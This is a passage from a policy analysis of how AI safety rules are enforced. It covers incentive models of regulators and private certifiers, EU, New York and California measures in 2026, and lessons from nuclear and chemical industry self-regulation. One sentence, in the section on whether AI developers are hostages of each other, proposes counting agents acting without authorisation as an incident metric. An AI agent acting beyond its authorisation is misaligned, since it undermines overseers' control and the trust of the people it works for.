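Both models assume somebody enforces the standard. But enforcement costs money, and a regulator that skips it may be hard to tell from one that does its job. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators who each copy their most successful peer.

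In the paper's main calculations, safety costs a developer 0.5, and an unsafe developer loses 1.5 if its regulator enforces the rules. Regulators receive funding of 4 whenever users adopt AI. Enforcing the rules costs them 0.5, and punishing an unsafe developer costs another 0.5. A regulator that does nothing receives the same funding and avoids both costs, so regulators never gain by enforcing the rules. A heavier fine makes no difference, because no regulator imposes it. If unsafe AI harms users, they stop adopting AI altogether. If it is merely worse than safe AI, they keep using it and every developer is unsafe.

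Alalawi and colleagues first try rewarding regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. If the reward exceeds the cost of punishing by 1.5 and every user adopts AI, regulators benefit from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers benefit from being safe only while more than a third of regulators enforce. This can produce a cycle in which developers become safe, regulators find nobody to catch and stop enforcing, and developers become unsafe again.

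The second remedy works better. Users look up a regulator's record and adopt AI only if that regulator enforces the rules, so a regulator that doesn't enforce them loses its funding. If more than an eighth of users do this, regulators gain from enforcing the rules even when every developer is already safe, unless enforcement costs more than the funding it protects. When Alalawi and colleagues raised the cost of enforcement from 0.5 to 5, safe development no longer took hold, and users also went without some AI that would have been worth its risks.

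This may not work well for frontier AI. The regulator in the model depends on revenue tied to adoption, which makes it more like a private certifier than a public agency with a fixed budget. The model also assumes that seeing regulators' records is no burden to users, whereas the users in Bashir and colleagues' simulations stopped checking when it was too burdensome. And users have little reason to insist on enforcement against harms to strangers.

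### Paying private regulators

Some governments may prefer to hire others to check developers' safety. In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed *regulatory markets*, in which a government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators. Each developer must use one of these regulators, and competition among them is supposed to make them better at finding problems. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines how the government should pay them.

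A private regulator in the model can invest in good tests, which leaves it 1 unit worse off, or do almost nothing. It detects 60% of unsafe developers if it invests and none if it doesn't. Developers see how good their regulator is before deciding how safe to be, so they can choose to be safe under a good regulator and unsafe under a poor one.

Bova and colleagues recommend a *vigilant incentive* over the obvious scheme, a *bounty*, which pays a regulator only for catching unsafe developers. Under a vigilant incentive, the government pays every regulator but takes the money back if it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2, the regulators' payoffs are as follows.

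| Developers' behaviour | Good regulator, bounty | Poor regulator, bounty | Good regulator, vigilant | Poor regulator, vigilant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because it describes how developers behave when they watch their regulator and a good regulator deters them. Under a bounty, a good regulator deters the behaviour it would be paid to find, so it loses money and gives up. Developers then cut corners under regulators that notice nothing. Under the vigilant scheme, the good regulator keeps its payment because its developers are safe, and the poor one loses its payment because its developers are not.

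The payment has to exceed the extra cost of good tests, which is 1 here. If poor regulators caught half of the unsafe developers, the payment would have to exceed 1.33, because poor regulators would sometimes keep it too. The first row shows why the scheme doesn't work perfectly. Once developers are safe out of habit, a poor regulator earns more than a good one, so inspection standards can slip until a developer takes advantage.

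Bova and colleagues also compare this market with a government that inspects developers itself and is as good at it as the private regulators. The government deters more unsafe behaviour, but it also slows developers down where the risk is low enough that speed would be better for society. Private regulators give up in those cases because the scheme isn't profitable for them. But Bova and colleagues find that over-regulation stops being an important concern once accidents do enough harm to outsiders, which weakens the case for preferring private regulators where AI is most dangerous.

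A government can take back a regulator's fee only if it learns what the regulator missed. Complaints and spot checks might reveal common faults. But for a rare catastrophe, the first evidence of a missed danger could be the catastrophe itself, and losing a fee would be a tiny penalty by comparison. The vigilant scheme therefore needs a government with its own inspectors, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge.

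Two Californian proposals from 2025 resemble parts of this scheme. Senate Bill 813, as first proposed, would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits. The attorney general could have revoked a body's licence if a model it had certified caused significant harm, which is a version of the vigilant incentive. But the defence would also have reduced developers' liability, so a lenient certifier could have left the public worse off than no certifier. Assembly Bill 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This would help with the problem in Alalawi and colleagues' model, where good and bad regulators look the same.

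### What the rules of 2026 check

Governments have mostly required developers to write down and disclose what they do about risk, through measures such as California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice.

| Measure | What it covers | Who checks | Penalty for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (enforced since 2 August 2026) | Documentation, copyright policy and a summary of training data; for the most advanced models, also how the developer handles risks of large-scale harm | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; orders to correct or withdraw a model |
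| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A published safety framework and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| California's SB 813 (as first proposed) | Safety of models whose developers ask for certification | Licensed private bodies | No certificate, and so no legal defence |
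| California's AB 1405 (as proposed) | The conduct of AI auditors | A state agency | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | Internal safety controls | An outside auditor and a committee of the company's board | None |

Only the EU's penalties are large enough to change a big developer's calculations directly. Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion and would gain €60 million by skipping a month of testing. The maximum EU fine is €1.2 billion, so a 5% chance of paying it would cancel the gain. A $3 million fine would offset only a small part of the gain, even if the developer were certain to pay it. A fine that small can still matter if the violation makes headlines or helps somebody win a lawsuit.

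The EU may deter developers more by restricting their systems than by threatening the maximum fine. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that orders to correct a problem will outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt more. If a quarter of the example developer's turnover came from the EU, one month off the European market would cost it about €830 million in sales. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the AI Office can impose such restrictions and evaluate a model before its release.

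Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, so it relies on the companies' good faith. An outside auditor could still help by telling rivals and the public whether a company keeps its promises. But if each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has much the same incentives as the low-quality regulators in Bova and colleagues' model, and there is no government to take back the fee.

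### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office used its new powers within a month, sending its first two groups of formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the first group covered model security, independent outside evaluations, and monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

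The second group went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Companies had been required to publish since August 2025, but the AI Office could not penalise anyone for the first year. Under a compliance-only norm, one would expect many companies not to publish, although some of these may have had only older models, for which the law allowed more time.

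If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. No fine appears to have followed by early December, when Mätzler was still drawing lessons from the first requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That is a short time for such an investigation. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that was among those urging the Commission to use its powers early, had warned that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Developers are still learning how likely a penalty is, and each month without one may lower their estimate.

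The AI Office also opened channels for people who may know about violations to report them. Employees and contractors can report a developer anonymously, which reduces the danger that kept some AI ethics staff silent. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer. But the public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, so outsiders harmed by a model have no equivalent route.

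In the United States, New York could not yet enforce the RAISE Act, and the federal government could not impose penalties under the accord.

### Will the largest companies write the rules?

Regulators depend on the companies they regulate for information and often for staff, and the largest companies can afford the most lobbyists. This may lead to *regulatory capture*, where the rules protect those companies from newcomers or require little of anyone.

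New York weakened its RAISE Act before it became law, after technology companies had lobbied against it. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. The final version dropped the ban, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and followed California's law more closely. The governor may have had other reasons for the changes, such as sparing companies two conflicting sets of rules.

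One reply is to bring the industry's influence into the open. Mark, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a self-regulatory body under government supervision, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. It could require expert testing before release and pay its staff market wages. Mark argues that every regulatory scheme risks capture, including the present one, where companies lobby in private. This is a fair point about lobbying, but each member firm would have a seat on the body's board, so the firms already at the frontier would help set the terms on which newcomers could join them.

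Asking less of small companies is a better way to keep regulation from favouring large ones. The EU reserves its heaviest duties for the most advanced models, and SB 53 requires a published safety framework only from frontier developers above a revenue threshold. These exemptions do not stop companies from weakening the rules for everyone. Having someone other than the developer choose and pay the inspectors would probably help with that. Bova and colleagues expect that developers who can choose their regulators will pay more to those that judge them favourably.

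### Can developers move to a more lenient place?

A government that fears losing its AI companies may weaken its rules, and other governments may then do the same. Alalawi and colleagues mention this possibility but do not model it.

The usual reply is that the EU regulates any company that sells there, wherever it has its headquarters, so a developer can escape the rules only by giving up its European customers. Suppose a model earns €20 million in the EU. Its developer will accept rules that cost €10 million but will leave if they cost €25 million. The EU can therefore impose more costly rules than a small market could, but only up to a limit. If a developer did leave, Europeans would lose a useful product and still be exposed to cyberattacks carried out with it from elsewhere.

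Governments can also put pressure on each other. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". In December 2025 he had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Such threats lower the penalty developers expect even if no law changes, because regulators may hesitate to use their powers. National rules would remove the competition between states, but companies might support them mainly to replace stricter state laws.

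### Do regulators know enough?

Alalawi and colleagues note that public evaluators have to compete with AI developers for researchers and computing power. Developers can pay researchers much more than governments can, and they control the computing power needed to study the largest models. A regulator that can't recognise a dangerous model may approve it or, if it knows about this weakness, demand paperwork instead.

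The EU has responded by recruiting outside experts. *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the AI Office will be supported by a panel of 60 independent specialists and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. The AI Office can also demand documents and access to a model, so it doesn't have to work out from scratch what the developer already knows.

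Expert regulators can do little without timely information. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. Yicai, a Chinese business news service that reported his remarks, adds that by March 2026 only eight of the EU's 27 member states had named their enforcement contact points, which were due the previous August. The delay suggests that the rules for specialists may be weakly enforced when they take effect, though it doesn't affect the AI Office's direct power over general-purpose models.

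Even a well-staffed regulator may not know how much it misses. Bova and colleagues found that a detection rate of about 60% worked best in their example, but they admit that nobody knows what rate real inspectors would achieve. A regulator could estimate it by giving inspectors models with planted flaws and counting how many they find, but the test would only measure how well they find the kinds of flaw somebody had already thought of.

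## What has kept safety standards from eroding in other hazardous industries?

Regulators often know less about a technology than the companies that use it, so some hazardous industries have also tried to police themselves. The US nuclear power and chemical industries both set up programmes after disasters damaged public trust in all their companies. The nuclear programme is widely credited with raising safety standards and keeping them high for more than four decades. The chemical programme has a mixed record on accidents and a poor one on pollution.

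### How nuclear utilities inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but it deepened a slump in which utilities cancelled 97 planned plants and lost billions of dollars (Ellis, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, 2015). A panel appointed by President Carter recommended an industry safety body (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010), and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year.

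INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes staff from other utilities, watches operators at work and compares what it sees with INPO's standards. Between visits, INPO monitors operating data and shares lessons from one plant's mistakes with the others. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, calls this process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

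INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5 and shows the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. An executive whose plant did badly therefore sits among peers who know its grade and whose own companies would suffer if it had an accident. Joseph Rees named his 1994 book on the industry, *Hostages of Each Other*, after this dependence.

A poor assessment can also cost a utility money. Insurers refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) points to INPO's ties with a mutual insurer that the utilities own. Utilities have a further reason to watch each other because federal law makes every reactor operator help pay for a major accident at any plant, as Reddy explains in a blog post on AI insurance. Suppose ten operators would split a $10 billion bill equally, and one badly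 run plant has a 1% chance of such an accident each year. The other nine operators would each expect to lose $10 million a year because of that plant, so together they would gain from spending up to $90 million a year to make it safe.

If peer pressure fails, INPO can turn to the NRC. By 2000 it had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

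### Did INPO make nuclear power safer?

Rees credits self-regulation with much of the improvement in nuclear safety after Three Mile Island. Camacho notes that the United States has had no nuclear accident since INPO began, and cites a 1998 MIT study that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused, because every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it and there are no non-members to compare. The NRC also tightened its own requirements after the accident. In the early 1980s, while the industry was building up INPO, the NRC considered regulating more strictly how utilities were organised and managed, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Utilities may have worked hard at self-regulation to avoid those stricter rules.

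Nuclear operators also had a commercial reason to improve. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Much of what INPO asks for therefore pays for itself, so its record is weaker evidence that an industry can sustain precautions that bring no financial return.

INPO has missed serious problems too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the corrosion in time.

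The public cannot easily judge how often this happens because INPO keeps its grades and plant reports confidential. Defenders of this confidentiality argue that operators admit mistakes more readily in private. Critics reply that people who live near a plant have a right to know its grade. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. The secrecy probably makes operators more candid, but it also means the public has to trust an industry body to act on bad news.

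### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join.

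*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a programme that could require little of its members. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a factory or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but never had, partly because antitrust law limits how competitors may punish each other.

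Outsiders had trouble getting even basic information. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that a campaign group phoned 192 member facilities in 1992 with nine questions about policies they were supposed to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. The association introduced peer reviews in 1996, but when the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

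### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used emissions data that 3,606 chemical facilities reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

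Companies that joined were larger and better known than those that did not, and they were dirtier than others in their line of business. This fits one of the main obstacles to self-regulation listed in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004), which is that companies with poor records may join to benefit from the other members' good reputation.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members of similar size, visibility and pollution. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after joining, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But most members had joined at the start, so this test relied on the few that joined late or left early. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it. They also note that members may have looked dirtier because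 they reported their emissions more carefully.

The industry's toxic emissions fell by almost half over the period. After 1990, members kept improving at roughly their earlier pace, while non-members improved faster than before, possibly because the programme drew the attention of campaigners and regulators to them.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins by looking for influences on joining that should not affect a plant's own pollution. For example, local pressure that forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey makes joining cheaper for the whole company but does nothing directly to its plant in Louisiana. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable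 plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing almost four years of average progress.

The method fails if what the company learns in New Jersey also helps it clean up in Louisiana, but that error would make the programme look better than it was. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft covering fewer plants, found no reliable average effect on pollution per employee in most of its calculations, and in several others it found that air pollution per employee rose by 7 to 9%. None of these versions shows that the programme reduced pollution.

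### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable result in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, which covers accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Member plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for non-members. But the paper estimates that the programme reduced the members' rate by 69%, to about 1.32 from the 4.31 it would have been otherwise.

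This estimate calls for caution because it implies that members would otherwise have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members, and it is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than usual. The effect on fatal accidents was not significant even at that level. When the economists instead matched member plants with similar non-member plants, the estimated reduction fell from 2.99 accidents per 100 plants to 0.66.

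If the programme did reduce accidents but not pollution, the most likely reason is that preventing accidents was in the companies' interest. Fewer accidents mean lower liability and insurance costs, and managers can prevent some of them by being more attentive. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and regulators did not restrict many of the chemicals in the data. Members thus seem to have kept only the promises that benefited them financially, which is a form of decoupling.

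The benefit may also have faded. Li and colleagues applied a similar method to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. Perhaps only the early adopters had improved, or the rest of the industry had caught up.

### What outside certification added

Defenders of Responsible Care answered its critics by promising outside checks. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), one defender pointed to a new management system and a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every member had to obtain certification from an independent auditor every three years.

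*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no discernible effect on emissions, although Li and colleagues had cited a 2013 draft of the study as evidence of a reduction. Li and colleagues' own study, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents in either its draft or published version.

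These results count against the idea that an independent auditor is enough, though they don't prove that certification did nothing, since serious accidents are rare and a small effect would be hard to detect. The auditors certified management practices, and a company can have an orderly system for managing its pollution and still pollute. Similarly, an AI auditor who checks only that a developer has a procedure for dangerous capabilities could certify a developer that still handles them unsafely.

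Responsible Care may still have done what its members most wanted, which was to protect them from the effects of each other's accidents. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied how an accident at one chemical company affected the share prices of others. The damage to other companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry created Responsible Care. Investors apparently became less likely to blame the whole industry for one company's accident, which would have given each company less reason to worry about the others.

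### Conditions that separate the two industries

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs well-informed outsiders to administer penalties. They attribute INPO's success partly to the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that effective programmes have impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules. The two industries differed in several ways at once, so two cases are too few to tell which difference mattered most.

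| Condition | US nuclear power | US chemical industry |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | An accident anywhere threatens every plant | The public blamed the whole industry, but less of the harm spread once the programme existed |
| Competition | Mostly local monopolies with regulated prices when INPO began | Many companies sell to the same customers |
| Observable performance | Inspectors from outside the company, and counts of unplanned shutdowns | Self-assessment until peer reviews and later certification |
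| Power to expel | A utility that left could have trouble with its insurance | The association had the power but had not used it by 2000 |
| Regulator in reserve | INPO can refer a plant to the NRC, which can close it | Regulators enforced their own rules but not the programme's codes |

Researchers often recommend borrowing from nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that they are quite optimistic that AI safety regulation can build on methods such as requiring operators to show that risks are below a set limit. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons from nuclear power and aviation for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, and argues that these bodies can use the companies' own expertise. How much an AI version of INPO could achieve depends on whether the industry meets the conditions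 in the table.

### Are AI developers hostages of each other?

Trout argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation, which gives developers a common interest in preventing one. So far, though, developers have been able to gain from a rival's trouble, as Anthropic did when users left ChatGPT over the Pentagon dispute, although that episode was far milder than Three Mile Island. Barnett and King's results suggest that companies' reputations become more closely tied after a crisis, so developers might start to police each other only after a disaster.

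Competition is a bigger obstacle. When INPO began, a utility in Ohio would not have lost customers by teaching one in Georgia how to avoid a fault. Frontier developers sell to the same customers and are often only months ahead of one another, so a developer that shares how it controls a new model may also reveal to rivals how the model works.

Competition does not necessarily erode safety. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of US reactors to companies that compete in electricity markets, and the economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety at those reactors did not get worse. But a reactor's owner can usually sell all its power at the market price and earns nothing while the reactor is shut, so the owner benefits from keeping it reliable. Unlike an AI developer, the owner is also not racing competitors.

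Nuclear operators can also compare their records, because they agree on what counts as an unplanned shutdown. The closest equivalent for AI might be the number of times an agent acts without authorisation. Some of the literature on the nuclear analogy recommends that developers decide in advance which events they must report. Without a common definition and similar monitoring, a developer that looked hard for incidents would find more of them and appear less safe, much as careful reporting may have made Responsible Care's members appear to pollute more. Even good counts would be little help in predicting a kind of failure that had never occurred, as the Davis-Besse case suggests.

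### Who could punish a careless developer?

A developer expelled from the Frontier Model Forum would be embarrassed but could keep training and selling models. INPO's judgement matters more because insurers and the NRC act on it. Trout therefore proposes that governments require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual insurer. Because each developer would then help pay for disasters at the others, it would have a reason to inspect them. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned.

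Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research, and acknowledges that such a mutual is unlikely to form without a mandate. With only five or six developers as members, it would spread losses across far fewer policyholders than most insurers do, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt it. Its main value would be the inspections it paid for before such a catastrophe.

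AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a related case for insurer-funded ratings. Car insurers fund an institute that rates vehicles, and they want accurate ratings because they pay for the crashes. An auditor hired by a developer has no such stake. The comparison is weaker for catastrophic AI risks, because car insurers learn from millions of crashes, while AI insurers would have almost no past losses to learn from.

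The European Union comes closest to having a regulator that could back up an AI industry body, since its AI Office can restrict a model's sale. The body could report a member to the AI Office, as INPO reported plants to the NRC. No US agency has comparable authority over frontier models. When a US commission considered an INPO for offshore oil drilling after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, its co-chairman said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal. The NRC made INPO's warnings hard to ignore, and an AI industry body without a similar regulator would lack that support.

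Even in nuclear power, the arrangement may not last. Camacho reports that the NRC plans fewer inspections, partly because its chair considers the industry's safety culture very strong. If utilities behave well because they fear the NRC, their good record could become the reason for weakening the agency.

INPO also has to win over new companies. Only one of the nine in a federal pilot programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others say they may join later, and many haven't built anything yet, so it is too early to say they have refused. INPO also developed its methods for large conventional reactors, and they may not suit small ones. But the start-ups did not live through Three Mile Island, and a consultant told Camacho that they tend to see INPO as more red tape because they have not experienced its benefits. They will still need government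 approval and insurance to run a commercial reactor, which gives the established industry some influence over them. A new AI developer can train and release a model in the United States without either.
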